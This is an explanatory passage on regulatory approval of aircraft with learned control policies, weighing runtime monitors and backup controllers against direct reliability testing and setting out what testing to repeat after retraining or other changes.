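A regulator can approve an aircraft that uses a learned policy either by requiring the policy itself to meet the reliability requirement, or by approving the whole system because a trusted monitor and backup controller keep it within limits. The draft joint standard is closer to the first approach, since it treats a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. The X-62A flew under the second, while its policies were still unproven.

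The main argument for approving the bounded system is that tests cannot show that a policy is extremely reliable, as Butler and Finelli found for software, whereas a proof about the monitor and backup still holds when the policy is retrained. ASTM F3269 is already a standard practice for bounding complex aircraft functions this way. Aviation practice also sometimes allows a lower assurance level for a component when an independent component protects against its errors. This could bring more learned controllers within the draft standard's limit of level C.

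One argument for testing the policy itself is that the monitor protects only against breaches of specified limits. The backup may also be unsafe, as the first version of Lee's shield seems to have been.

A monitor and backup can give much less protection if they share causes of failure with the policy. Suppose the policy alone would break a limit on 1 per cent of flights, and the monitor and backup prevent 99 per cent of these breaches. The system then fails on one flight in 10,000. But if a fifth of the policy's errors come from false airspeed readings, a monitor that uses the same sensor may miss all of these. If it does, the failure rate rises to about one flight in 480.

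The policy also affects how often the aircraft depends on its backup. If a backup fails once in 1,000 takeovers and the policy triggers it on one flight in ten, backup failures cause one accident in 10,000 flights. If a retrained policy triggers it on one flight in two, the accident rate rises to one in 2,000, although neither the monitor nor the backup has changed.

For an aircraft that can hover, land or level its wings, the stronger argument favors approving the bounded system against limits that protect people. The regulator should still require a measured failure rate for the policy alone, a record of takeovers, and evidence that the monitor doesn't share the policy's sources of error. An interceptor may have no safe fallback in its last seconds, so its success rate has to come from tests of the controller that flies it during those seconds.

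### What to repeat after a change

The FAA requires safety assurance for each new version of a learned system, but it also wants methods that keep the effort proportionate to the revision. This is difficult with a neural network, because a small change in the weights can affect its commands in any state. What a tester has to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | Repeat | Usually still valid |
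|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Failure-rate tests, searches and proofs that involve the network, under old and new conditions | Most of the hazard analysis, measurements of the vehicle, proof of the backup |
| Different vehicle, load or actuators | Simulated tests with a new vehicle model, flight replays, proof of the backup | Weather records, parts of the hazard analysis |
| Wider operating conditions | Hazard analysis, tests and simulator checks for the added range | Results in the old range |
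| New monitor or backup | Its proof, and tests of the handover in both directions | Results for the policy flying alone |

Retraining the policy partly invalidates the survey aircraft's 500 replayed flights. Replays that use recorded control commands are still evidence about the vehicle model. But the simulator's error also depends on the policy, because a new policy may fly faster or turn more sharply and reach states where the model is less accurate. The tester therefore needs new flights before claiming the 0.6 per cent limit for the new policy.

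Senczyszyn and colleagues retrained their drone for heavy wind but gave no new success rates for calm air or the unfamiliar obstacle, so it is unclear whether retraining improved or reduced those rates. Testing under both old and new conditions, as the National Academies advise, would show how they changed.

Widening the range of conditions requires less new testing if the network stays the same. Suppose the survey operator wants to fly in winds up to 15 metres per second, and 5 per cent of flights would meet winds between 12 and 15. If 299 simulated flights in that range all succeed, the failure rate there is at most 1 per cent, which adds at most 0.05 percentage points to the simulated failure rate over all flights. The operator also has to make real flights in the stronger wind to check the simulator, and these are likely to take much longer than the simulated ones.

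A policy that learns in flight has no fixed version to test. If it updated once a second, it would change about 3,000 times during 2,995 one-second test runs. The FAA says assurance would have to be part of the learning process or the operating environment, and new regulations might require active monitoring or recurrent certification. Approving the bounded system is more plausible for such a policy, because a proof that holds for every policy also holds for one that keeps changing.

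### Signs that the evidence is weak

A reviewer can find many weaknesses without running a simulation. They can quickly check whether the test report identifies the network file and software version that the operator intends to fly. A count reported without the number of attempts, such as the published count of X-62A intercepts, is a warning sign. The reviewer should also ask when the testers set the limits and whether they left out any runs.

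A report with no failures needs a closer look, because the controller may be very good or the testers may have stayed far from its limits. Testing in harder conditions until the controller fails would show how much margin it has and whether the tests can detect a failure at all. For the survey aircraft, repeated failures starting at a wind speed of 18 metres per second would make the claim about 12 more credible, while failures starting at 12.5 would be a reason to lower the wind limit or run more tests near 12.

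The reviewer can also change one assumption at a time and recalculate. For example, if the operator made ten real flights on each of 50 days, only 50 flights might count as independent. The limit on simulator error would then rise from 0.6 to 5.8 per cent and the total from 1.0 to 6.2 per cent, so the first claim would fail even though every recorded flight succeeded.
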